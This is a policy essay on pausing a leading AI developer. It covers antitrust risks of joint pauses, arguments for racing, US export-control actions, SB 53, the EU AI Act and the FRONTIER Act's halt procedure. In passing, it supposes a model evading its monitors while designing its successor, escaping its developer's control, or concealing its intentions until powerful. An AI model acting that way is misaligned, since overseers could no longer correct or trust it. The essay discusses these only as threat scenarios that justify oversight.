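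Even if a court judged the pause under the rule of reason, it might still find it illegal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. They can expect suits from customers and from state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

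On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would reduce what subscribers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the approving replies of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis as the acceptance. It cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

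Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and its policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

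This case looks weak on the public record, since praising someone's essay is very different from agreeing to delay a product. But even if it fails, it could make companies more careful about what they say to each other. The plaintiffs don't object to companies lobbying for regulation or for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says the danger lies in leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" among profit-making companies.

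An exemption from Congress would remove most of the legal risk, but the companies are unlikely to get one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and federal regulators, and that the administration called the request "moat-digging". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree. A US waiver would also cover only American law, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that the companies have nobody to ask for an exemption in Europe.

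Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request as "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks readers to remember, before deciding whether an industry may police itself, that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. This suspicion is a stronger objection to a joint pause than to a lone one, because if every company stops at once, the leader keeps its lead, guaranteed by an agreement its competitors have signed.

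Most antitrust specialists also dislike the idea of an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of them how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. The most common answer was that the companies need no exemption but that guidance would help. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells a company in advance whether the department intends to challenge a plan. One respondent noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another cited the engineers' case and objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition at all, because any number of other social aims could then justify a cartel.

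A guidance letter from the Justice Department would be useful, but it would not stop a subscriber from suing. It would do more for milder forms of cooperation. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead proposed that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Joint research is much easier to defend than a joint halt. For a halt, Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold, since companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Under such a statute, however, the government would be imposing the halt.

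None of this prevents a company from stopping on its own. Section 1 applies only to agreements, and a company that is racing alone has no one to make an agreement with.

### A promise that may never fall due

The case for stopping only together assumes that no single company or country can slow things down alone, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* puts it. That assumption is false when only one party is racing. A promise to stop only if others do also works oddly in that case, and how oddly depends on why only one party is racing.

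Anthropic promised to pause if "other developers at or near the frontier" did the same. If its rivals were far behind, there would be no such developers, and one could say that the condition was already met because Anthropic had nobody left to wait for. But the same essay says that a meaningful pause needs "multiple well-resourced labs", and on that reading the condition could never be met. The wording supports either conclusion, and Anthropic would choose between them.

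If the other parties are pursuing different goals, they have no AGI project to halt. They could promise not to start one, but that would be a new agreement, probably between governments, and the leader could keep building during the talks.

The promise to stop if the others do works as intended only when the others really have stopped and one company carries on. That company must then stop immediately if it made the promise, but a company determined to race to the end probably didn't make it.

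Alaga and Schuett's scheme works better when only one developer is racing, because the company whose model fails the test must pause first, as soon as it fails. If no other company has a similar model, the notice to competitors has no effect and the remaining steps go ahead unchanged.

Defenders of conditional commitment can still argue that a halt would draw new competitors into the race. Even a government that had settled for using other countries' AI might see a chance to lead. The leader's halt would then change the situation from the one in the second table back to the one in the first.

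But the leader's progress also helps its followers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

Even if followers do speed up, the leader has reason to resume only when one of them comes close. Lifland would stop first even in a race with a serious rival. He wants American developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that they mean it, and then to try very hard for an international deal. He would have them resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as they can without losing. He does not think the United States has a comfortable lead. He wants the deal because he expects that making the risk very small would take many years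 of slowdown, far longer than the lead would last.

A company that stops before the others agree to stop gives up some bargaining power, but it can still threaten to resume. The choice between stopping first and waiting for an agreement mainly affects who is worse off if negotiations drag on. A leader that keeps building until everyone has signed leaves the public exposed to the risk in the meantime, while one that stops first loses part of its lead.

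## The view that the leader should keep going

Some people think that nobody should halt the leader, at least for now. They disagree about whether it should slow down.

Some reject even a slowdown. Two days after Amodei and other executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He wants the United States to keep its lead over China (CNA, 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*). According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told the country "We can't pause", because the Chinese wouldn't, and had said that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters". In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) describes two ways to win, either by publishing the open model that everyone else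 builds on or by being first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both.

Amodei also rejects stopping, but he wants developers to slow down enough to get through "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" safely. An argument against racing at full speed therefore mostly doesn't apply to his position, but he still has to defend continuing at all.

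### The dangerous rival

If the leader stops, a careless company or an authoritarian state may build AGI first. How bad that would be depends on what it could do with its lead. It might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, through recursive self-improvement. A country that is slightly ahead when AI takes over AI research could pull further ahead each month, until it could disable its rivals' weapons or computer networks before they had anything comparable. Bessent's remark makes sense only if something like this is possible, because if a country that fell behind could catch up again, plenty of other things would still matter.

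Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts that a lead in AI can give one party a decisive advantage. He argues that AI has no finish line, that competitors copy each advance, and that even America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Armies are also slow to adopt new models. Graylin notes that a model can need more than 12 months to get American security accreditation, and cites reports that planners of recent US operations in Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. A lead of a few months might therefore disappear before an army could use it. This is good evidence about today's models, but weaker evidence about a system that could do years of weapons research in a few months, which is the case that worries people who think a decisive advantage is possible.

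Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, think it wouldn't. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that current methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend, so it hardly matters who builds it first.

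The argument that the leader should keep going because its rivals are dangerous is weakest when no rival is racing, since it then depends on the prediction that a halt would tempt a dictatorship to start. The belief that AGI would give its builder a decisive advantage also gives every other country a reason to fear the leader, and perhaps to sabotage it.

A milder version of the argument holds, because a government with much better AI could increase its control at home and bully its neighbours without dominating the world. That is a reason for democracies to keep some lead, but a country that is years ahead could slow down a great deal and still be ahead. Amodei accepts part of this. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei's November essay as arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

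### What the winner does next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern considers a scenario that gives people who favour racing most of what they want. The United States races, China doesn't, and the United States gets AGI a year or two ahead. Gwern considers this highly plausible, since "it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing". But everyone else learns from the victory that AGI is possible, and learns a good deal about how to build it. China declares an emergency and starts its own crash programme, and Gwern asks what happens then.

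One answer is to prevent anyone else from building AGI. This would require massive sabotage, or a worldwide ban that the winner was prepared to enforce with air strikes on a nuclear power. It would also have to work indefinitely, because a rival that lost its data centres could rebuild them. Gwern compares this with John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow before the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal, which might have preserved the American monopoly but was never going to happen. Export controls on chips are much more realistic, but they only delay a rival.

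The winner could share the technology instead, but it would have to hand its most powerful system to the rival it raced to beat. If it is willing to do that afterwards, it could have offered the same deal before the race. Licensing access while keeping the model at home would be less drastic, but it would leave China dependent on an American supplier. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow AI on terms that put it permanently in second place. It would probably dislike a licence with the same effect.

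To stay ahead forever, the leader can never pause for longer than its lead. If recursive self-improvement made the gap grow on its own, the leader might eventually be safe from pursuit, but only by letting the process run. Amodei cannot easily rely on this answer, because he has called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company (quoted by Lifland).

The winner might also do nothing in particular, enjoying a year of very fast growth while its rivals catch up. Gwern suspects that governments would drift into this because it is the easiest course. He also dismisses the idea of asking the AGIs for a way out, since a cleverer adviser doesn't help if the winner refuses to carry out the only workable plans.

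Amodei's best reply would probably be that the winner could use its lead for defence. He expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools for protecting people against AI that others build carelessly. A winner could spend its year repairing software, preparing for engineered diseases and working out how to control its own systems, and could share much of this work without sharing the model. That is a real use for a lead, but the defences would have to be ready within the year and still work against the more capable systems that come later. This argument also gives the winner no reason to make its AI more capable than the defensive work requires.

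### The cost of waiting

The argument from delay is that if AI could cure most diseases, every month without it means more deaths. Amodei thinks AI could do this within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that researchers cured only a few years later. This argument does not depend on there being rivals. It applies fully to a lone racer, because nobody else is about to supply the cures if that racer stops.

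The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who for years was best known for warning about superintelligence, has worked out the most detailed version of this view. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

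Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that success would reduce everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to one in three.

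The 97% figure is a break-even point for average life expectancy, and Bostrom does not call such a risk acceptable. It also has little bearing on a halt, because most people who want one, seemingly even Yudkowsky and Soares, expect to build the system eventually. Bostrom also models the more relevant choice between launching now and launching later, when the system may be safer. In most of his cases, the best delay is at most a few years. It is longest when the danger starts high and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. A short wait is enough if research makes very fast progress, and waiting achieves little when there is almost no progress.

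A simpler calculation is more favourable to waiting. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.75 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, cutting it by a tenth would be more than enough. Bostrom's timing models instead assume that everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. This matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but most people's deaths are decades away, so the models overstate the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three.

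The models also include only people alive now. If future generations matter too, extinction is far worse, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays could then be worthwhile. Among people alive now, the old and the sick have the most to gain from hurrying, and a healthy child has more to lose than they do. But people's opinions don't always follow their age. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65 and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent".

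Much of the benefit may not require superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if narrower medical AI made it clear that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for superintelligence with the same risk of dying that they now face in less than ten. Lost wealth is a weaker reason to hurry than lost lives, because most of it would only be delayed, except for people who die poor in the meantime.

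### Saving the lead for later

Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it and use it to help them. In his model, progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months, then fast for about a year, before the easy problems run out. He thinks it is sometimes worth speeding up beforehand to reach this period sooner.

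This is one reason to treat a lead as time to save for later. A leader that is a year ahead can stop for about a year before anyone overtakes it, but it can use that year only once. *Slowing AI*, a short essay on "crunch time", the period just before developers deploy the critical models, gives further reasons to save the lead until then. By that point, researchers know better what a dangerous model looks like, governments are more alert, and the developer has an actual system to make safe. The essay cautions that nobody knows how much more valuable time is then than earlier. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may be less willing to pause again when it matters.

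I find this the best argument for continuing.

 It explains how someone can take the danger seriously and still oppose a halt today. Amodei used similar reasoning against a pause in 2023.

The argument applies only to a halt that uses up the lead. If every developer slows down equally, the leader stays as far ahead as before, so *Slowing AI* finds little conflict between slowing everyone now and slowing everyone later. A lone racer also keeps its lead during a halt if the others have stopped or aren't trying. If they are trying but are two years behind, it could halt for six months now and still keep most of its lead. Saving every week makes most sense when the lead is short, but then there may be too little to be worth saving. Lifland thinks the American lead is far too short.

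Letting the leader keep going and pause only before release assumes that release is the dangerous moment. With recursive self-improvement, the danger may begin earlier, inside the company, so the pause would have to cover internal research as well.

Above all, the leader has to stop when the time comes. The argument that time will be worth more later is as persuasive next month as it is today, so a company can't use it to decide when to stop. The temptation to continue also grows as the system becomes more valuable. Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September, said that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", so at least one person with inside knowledge did not trust them to slow down in time. Bostrom similarly argues that the value of safety tests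 depends on whether decision-makers are "willing and able" to act on the results.

A believable plan to stop later would name the trigger in advance and give someone other than the company the power to enforce it. Embedded evaluators, which a White House accord has also endorsed, could report that the company had reached the trigger, but Amodei's plan asks them only to check and report. Trump has more or less offered to be the enforcer. Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*, reports his view that AI needs no other guardrail. Relying on him would leave the decision to one man who opposes slowing down and whose term ends in January 2029. Letting the leader keep going now and stop later requires an enforcer with legal power over the company, most obviously its government.

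## The view that the developer's own government must hold the power to stop it

A developer that does not want to stop can rewrite its own policy or stay out of a pact, but it cannot opt out of a law. Its government can fine it, imprison its executives and shut its data centres. A government can also halt a company that honestly believes its system is safe and so would not stop itself.

Amodei accepts much of this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's warning in a November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single defector could put the public at risk. In a one-sided race, only one company could defect, so a voluntary rule works only if that company keeps it.

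If every serious developer is based in one country, that country's legislature may be able to solve the problem alone. A statute that made all American developers stop at the same threshold would put none of them at a disadvantage to the others. It would also remove the antitrust problem, because competitors would not have to agree among themselves to stop. A company could threaten to move abroad, but it would need chips and electricity there, and the US government could block the export of the chips.

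By December 2026 Congress had passed no such law, but the federal government had forced a company to withdraw its best models, using powers Congress had granted for other purposes.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. His advisers had disagreed about an earlier draft. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wanted little or no regulation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on the strongest models, and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles wanted a voluntary preview. The signed order is closest to Wiles's position. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the order does not create a licensing system and could not have,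 because it relies on no statute that would allow one.

The order's public terms concern models that are about to be released, so a company that did not release its best model might have nothing to submit. The detailed framework may go further, but few people outside the government and the companies can know. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

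On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more powerful model called Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing security concerns, ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. DW reported that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. Politico later wrote that officials and executives had settled the matter in "a whirlwind series of phone calls" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

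Anthropic objected to how the government exercised this power, but not to the government having it. In a statement reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

OpenAI came under pressure next. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, but said this should not become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic, after the company had agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick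 wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Customers got the model back on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

So the US government can take a model off the market within days, without going to court first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the "voluntary" order created a compulsory preapproval system in practice, and cites the treatment of both companies as proof.

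Export controls are poorly suited to stopping recursive self-improvement. They govern who may receive a technology, and American law counts showing it to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The June order therefore restricted access within Anthropic, but only for foreign nationals. American employees could lawfully have kept using Mythos 5 to design its successor. Losing the foreign researchers would slow that work, perhaps considerably, but the government would need a law about what the company does with the model to halt it.

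### What California and Europe can do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, said these duties would formalise what it and other frontier companies already did. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must address the risk that such a model escapes oversight, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its own assessments of that risk.

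California can't use SB 53 to order a halt. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, such as a false report or a broken commitment. A developer that published a plan to automate all its research, described the dangers accurately and then followed the plan could comply fully with the law.

The European Union has the power to block a model. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

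The duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. Under the Commission's guidelines, they apply from the start of the main training run, so they cover the development of a model that the company intends to sell in Europe. They mostly do not cover a model that the company uses only inside its San Francisco laboratory, even if that model designs every later model sold in Europe.

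### Three proposals for a power to block

The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Amodei's November essay set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and some control over the pace of the whole industry.

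| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks | "The government" |
| Test | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent catastrophic risk | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Evidence | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | A detailed case that Commerce makes itself | Tests by agencies or licensed outsiders |
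| Speed | Immediate if necessary | When the judge rules | Not specified |
| Appeal | A hearing at Commerce, then the courts | The judge decides afresh from the start | A "well-defined administrative process" |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Covered, including training |
| Automatic wait | None | None | Perhaps 60 to 90 days |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes. The list includes weapons of mass destruction (only biological ones in Anthropic's draft), cyberattacks and a model that escapes its developer's control.

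The FRONTIER Act requires every very large developer to hire an independent verification organisation, an auditor that the government licenses. Suppose the auditor concludes on 1 March that a model is evading its monitors while helping to design its successor, and that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

1. The auditor must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so by 4 March.
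2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that day. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but not if the danger is too close.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days. The Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order, but also appoints whoever runs the hearing.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the halt in place, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order before then.
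5. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a fresh finding each time.

A single case could stop a model for about four and a half months before any renewal. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge asks whether the Secretary acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, which is a much easier test for the government to pass than having to show that the Secretary was right. Disobeying the order costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to 10 years.

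An order also covers later models trained substantially on the halted model's outputs, weights or internal workings, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. This clause is especially important for recursive self-improvement. A company could not evade the order by training a near copy under a new name. But the clause might not cover a successor that the halted model only designed and that learned from other data, so the Secretary would have to name that successor in the order.

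The weakness of both bills is their reliance on imminence. During recursive self-improvement, the danger may build over several generations of models, none of which looks close to killing anyone when the company starts using it. The FRONTIER Act handles this slightly better because, on a natural reading, the risk must be present or impending but the harm may come later. A government lawyer could argue that a model already designing its successors without effective supervision poses a present risk. A company's lawyer would answer that the Act requires harm from "a single incident" and that nobody can say which incident it would be.

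Safety advocates thought Anthropic's version was much worse. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of letting the model run. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

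But Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text translated proposals the company had been making for months and left out some things it wanted. He said its newer ideas about pacing were not yet ready for legislative language (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces the reply). Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would accept, and that Anthropic would accept far too little. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

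In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the company's June framework, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and asked for an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration with power to block or reverse a release. By November he also wanted the government to be able to block internal training and internal use.

His waiting period would bar companies, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Unlike a power to block, it would take effect automatically, so nobody would have to prove that a particular model was dangerous. That suits a danger that grows gradually and is hard for outsiders to see. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable, and a developer could release many small improvements, each just under the threshold.

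Congress is not close to passing any of this. In September senators were negotiating a bill that would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter asking the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, and to have independent auditors examine models before internal as well as external deployment. Two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

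Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and say that AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so many Republicans would have to vote against their president.

### Making the developer pay afterwards

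A government can also let a developer build what it likes and make it pay for any harm. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the company took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the injury. A lack of care is hard to show when only one company does such work, because there is no normal practice to compare it with. Under strict liability, the company pays no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but have not settled whether training frontier AI is one of them.

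In one respect, a government can act more easily against a lone developer than against one of several. If only one company has a system able to do the damage, nobody has to work out whose model caused it.

Both rules are meant to make a company careful by threatening it with the cost of the harm. The threat weakens once the harm exceeds the company's assets, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". If *p* is the chance of a disaster, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets, the expected harm is *p* × *H*, but when *H* is larger than *A*, the company can expect to pay at most *p* × *A*.

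Suppose that a company has assets of $500 billion and runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $5 billion because it can't lose more than its assets. Spending $20 billion to halve the risk would cut the expected harm by $50 billion but the company's expected loss by only $2.5 billion, so a company that cared only about money would refuse. The gap widens as the possible harm grows, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone.

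Compulsory insurance would help a little. An insurer would charge more for riskier work and might send its own inspectors, so the company would pay some of the cost before anything went wrong. But insurers have limited assets too, and an insurer whose policy stops at $50 billion has no reason to care how far the damage might exceed that.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. The company would then pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm it caused. This works only if small accidents come before the large one. AI agents have already carried out smaller cyberattacks, but a system that conceals its intentions until it is powerful might give no such warning.

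Some bills would weaken liability further. In April 2026, Illinois legislators were considering one that would shield developers from liability in cases of catastrophe. Anthropic opposed it, telling Fortune (2026) that a transparency law should not become a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Defenders of shields usually argue that companies need legal certainty, and that protection can reward them for following approved safety practices. Shields are a poor trade for catastrophic risks, since the company already avoids paying for most of the damage.

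The FRONTIER Act would instead protect the auditors from liability. Nobody could sue a licensed verification organisation over a catastrophe unless the organisation's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This is presumably because few firms would audit a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection would leave an auditor with little to lose except its licence.

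### Abuse, capture and a government that wants to win

An official with the power to stop a company can also use that power to threaten it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration that vets models before release can extract concessions from companies whose revenue depends on its approval. The administration might begin with reasonable requests about safety and move on to requests about what a model may say about politics.

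The events of 2026 make this hard to dismiss. The day after the June order, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was motivated less by fear of Fable 5 than by a desire to punish Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military uses of Claude. The law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that a court then struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company as unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. In September, however, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation made under a different law, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

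Defenders of a blocking power reply that officials already have one, as events in June showed, and that a good statute would restrain them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to state the basis for each order, tell Congress within three days and publish final orders. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department tried to do so through export controls, the company could go straight to court.

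These are improvements, but they leave two gaps. The department could give a different reason for acting, such as foreign espionage. And no court can review a provisional order before the final one, except on a claim that the law itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The June shutdown lasted 19 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a vindictive Secretary could shut a model down for just as long, then withdraw the order without ever having to defend its merits before a judge.

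Anthropic's draft would prevent that, because a judge decides before anything stops. But the litigation could take a few weeks, which might be all the time available in an emergency. One compromise would be to let the Secretary act at once and require a judge to confirm the order within, say, a week. The existing bills give the Secretary either more or less freedom to act than this compromise would.

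Another complaint is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it against competitors. Axios reported that Sacks applied the phrase to Amodei's November plan. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this complaint, since its duties grow with the size of the developer. Only developers that over three years have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI must hire a licensed verification organisation. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. A start-up below that size that trained a frontier model would mainly have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. In a one-sided race the rules would also fall mainly on the leader, which weakens the charge that they protect it, although a rule that froze every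 developer in its current position would benefit the leader.

Regulatory capture could also happen less visibly. If only one company understands the most advanced systems, the regulator will have to hire its former employees, rely on its tests and believe its explanations. Licensed auditors help only if they know enough to disagree with the company. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the FRONTIER Act because it licenses such auditors instead of fixing technical standards in law, so their methods can improve as models do. But somebody has to judge the auditors, and a critical post on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

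The hardest case is a government that wants the race to continue. Every federal proposal so far depends on an official willing to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, but an auditor's warning only obliges the Secretary to consider one. Courts rarely force an agency to use a discretionary power. A president who believes that winning matters more than anything else can appoint a Secretary who agrees.

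A statute can reduce this problem by making the halt automatic, as Amodei's waiting period would, or by letting more than one authority request it. State governments are the obvious candidates. Yet the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 among them. Anthropic's draft goes further and, according to Hashim, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That makes sense if the main worry is fifty inconsistent sets of rules, but it removes a second chance to stop the company if the federal government refuses to act.

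Automatic rules don't help much if the government is the one racing. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the federal government took over the leading project or started a new one, its emergency power might not apply. Congress could close that gap with a few words, but it would still be asking an administration to halt a programme it had chosen to run.

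## The view that other countries must be able to stop the racer

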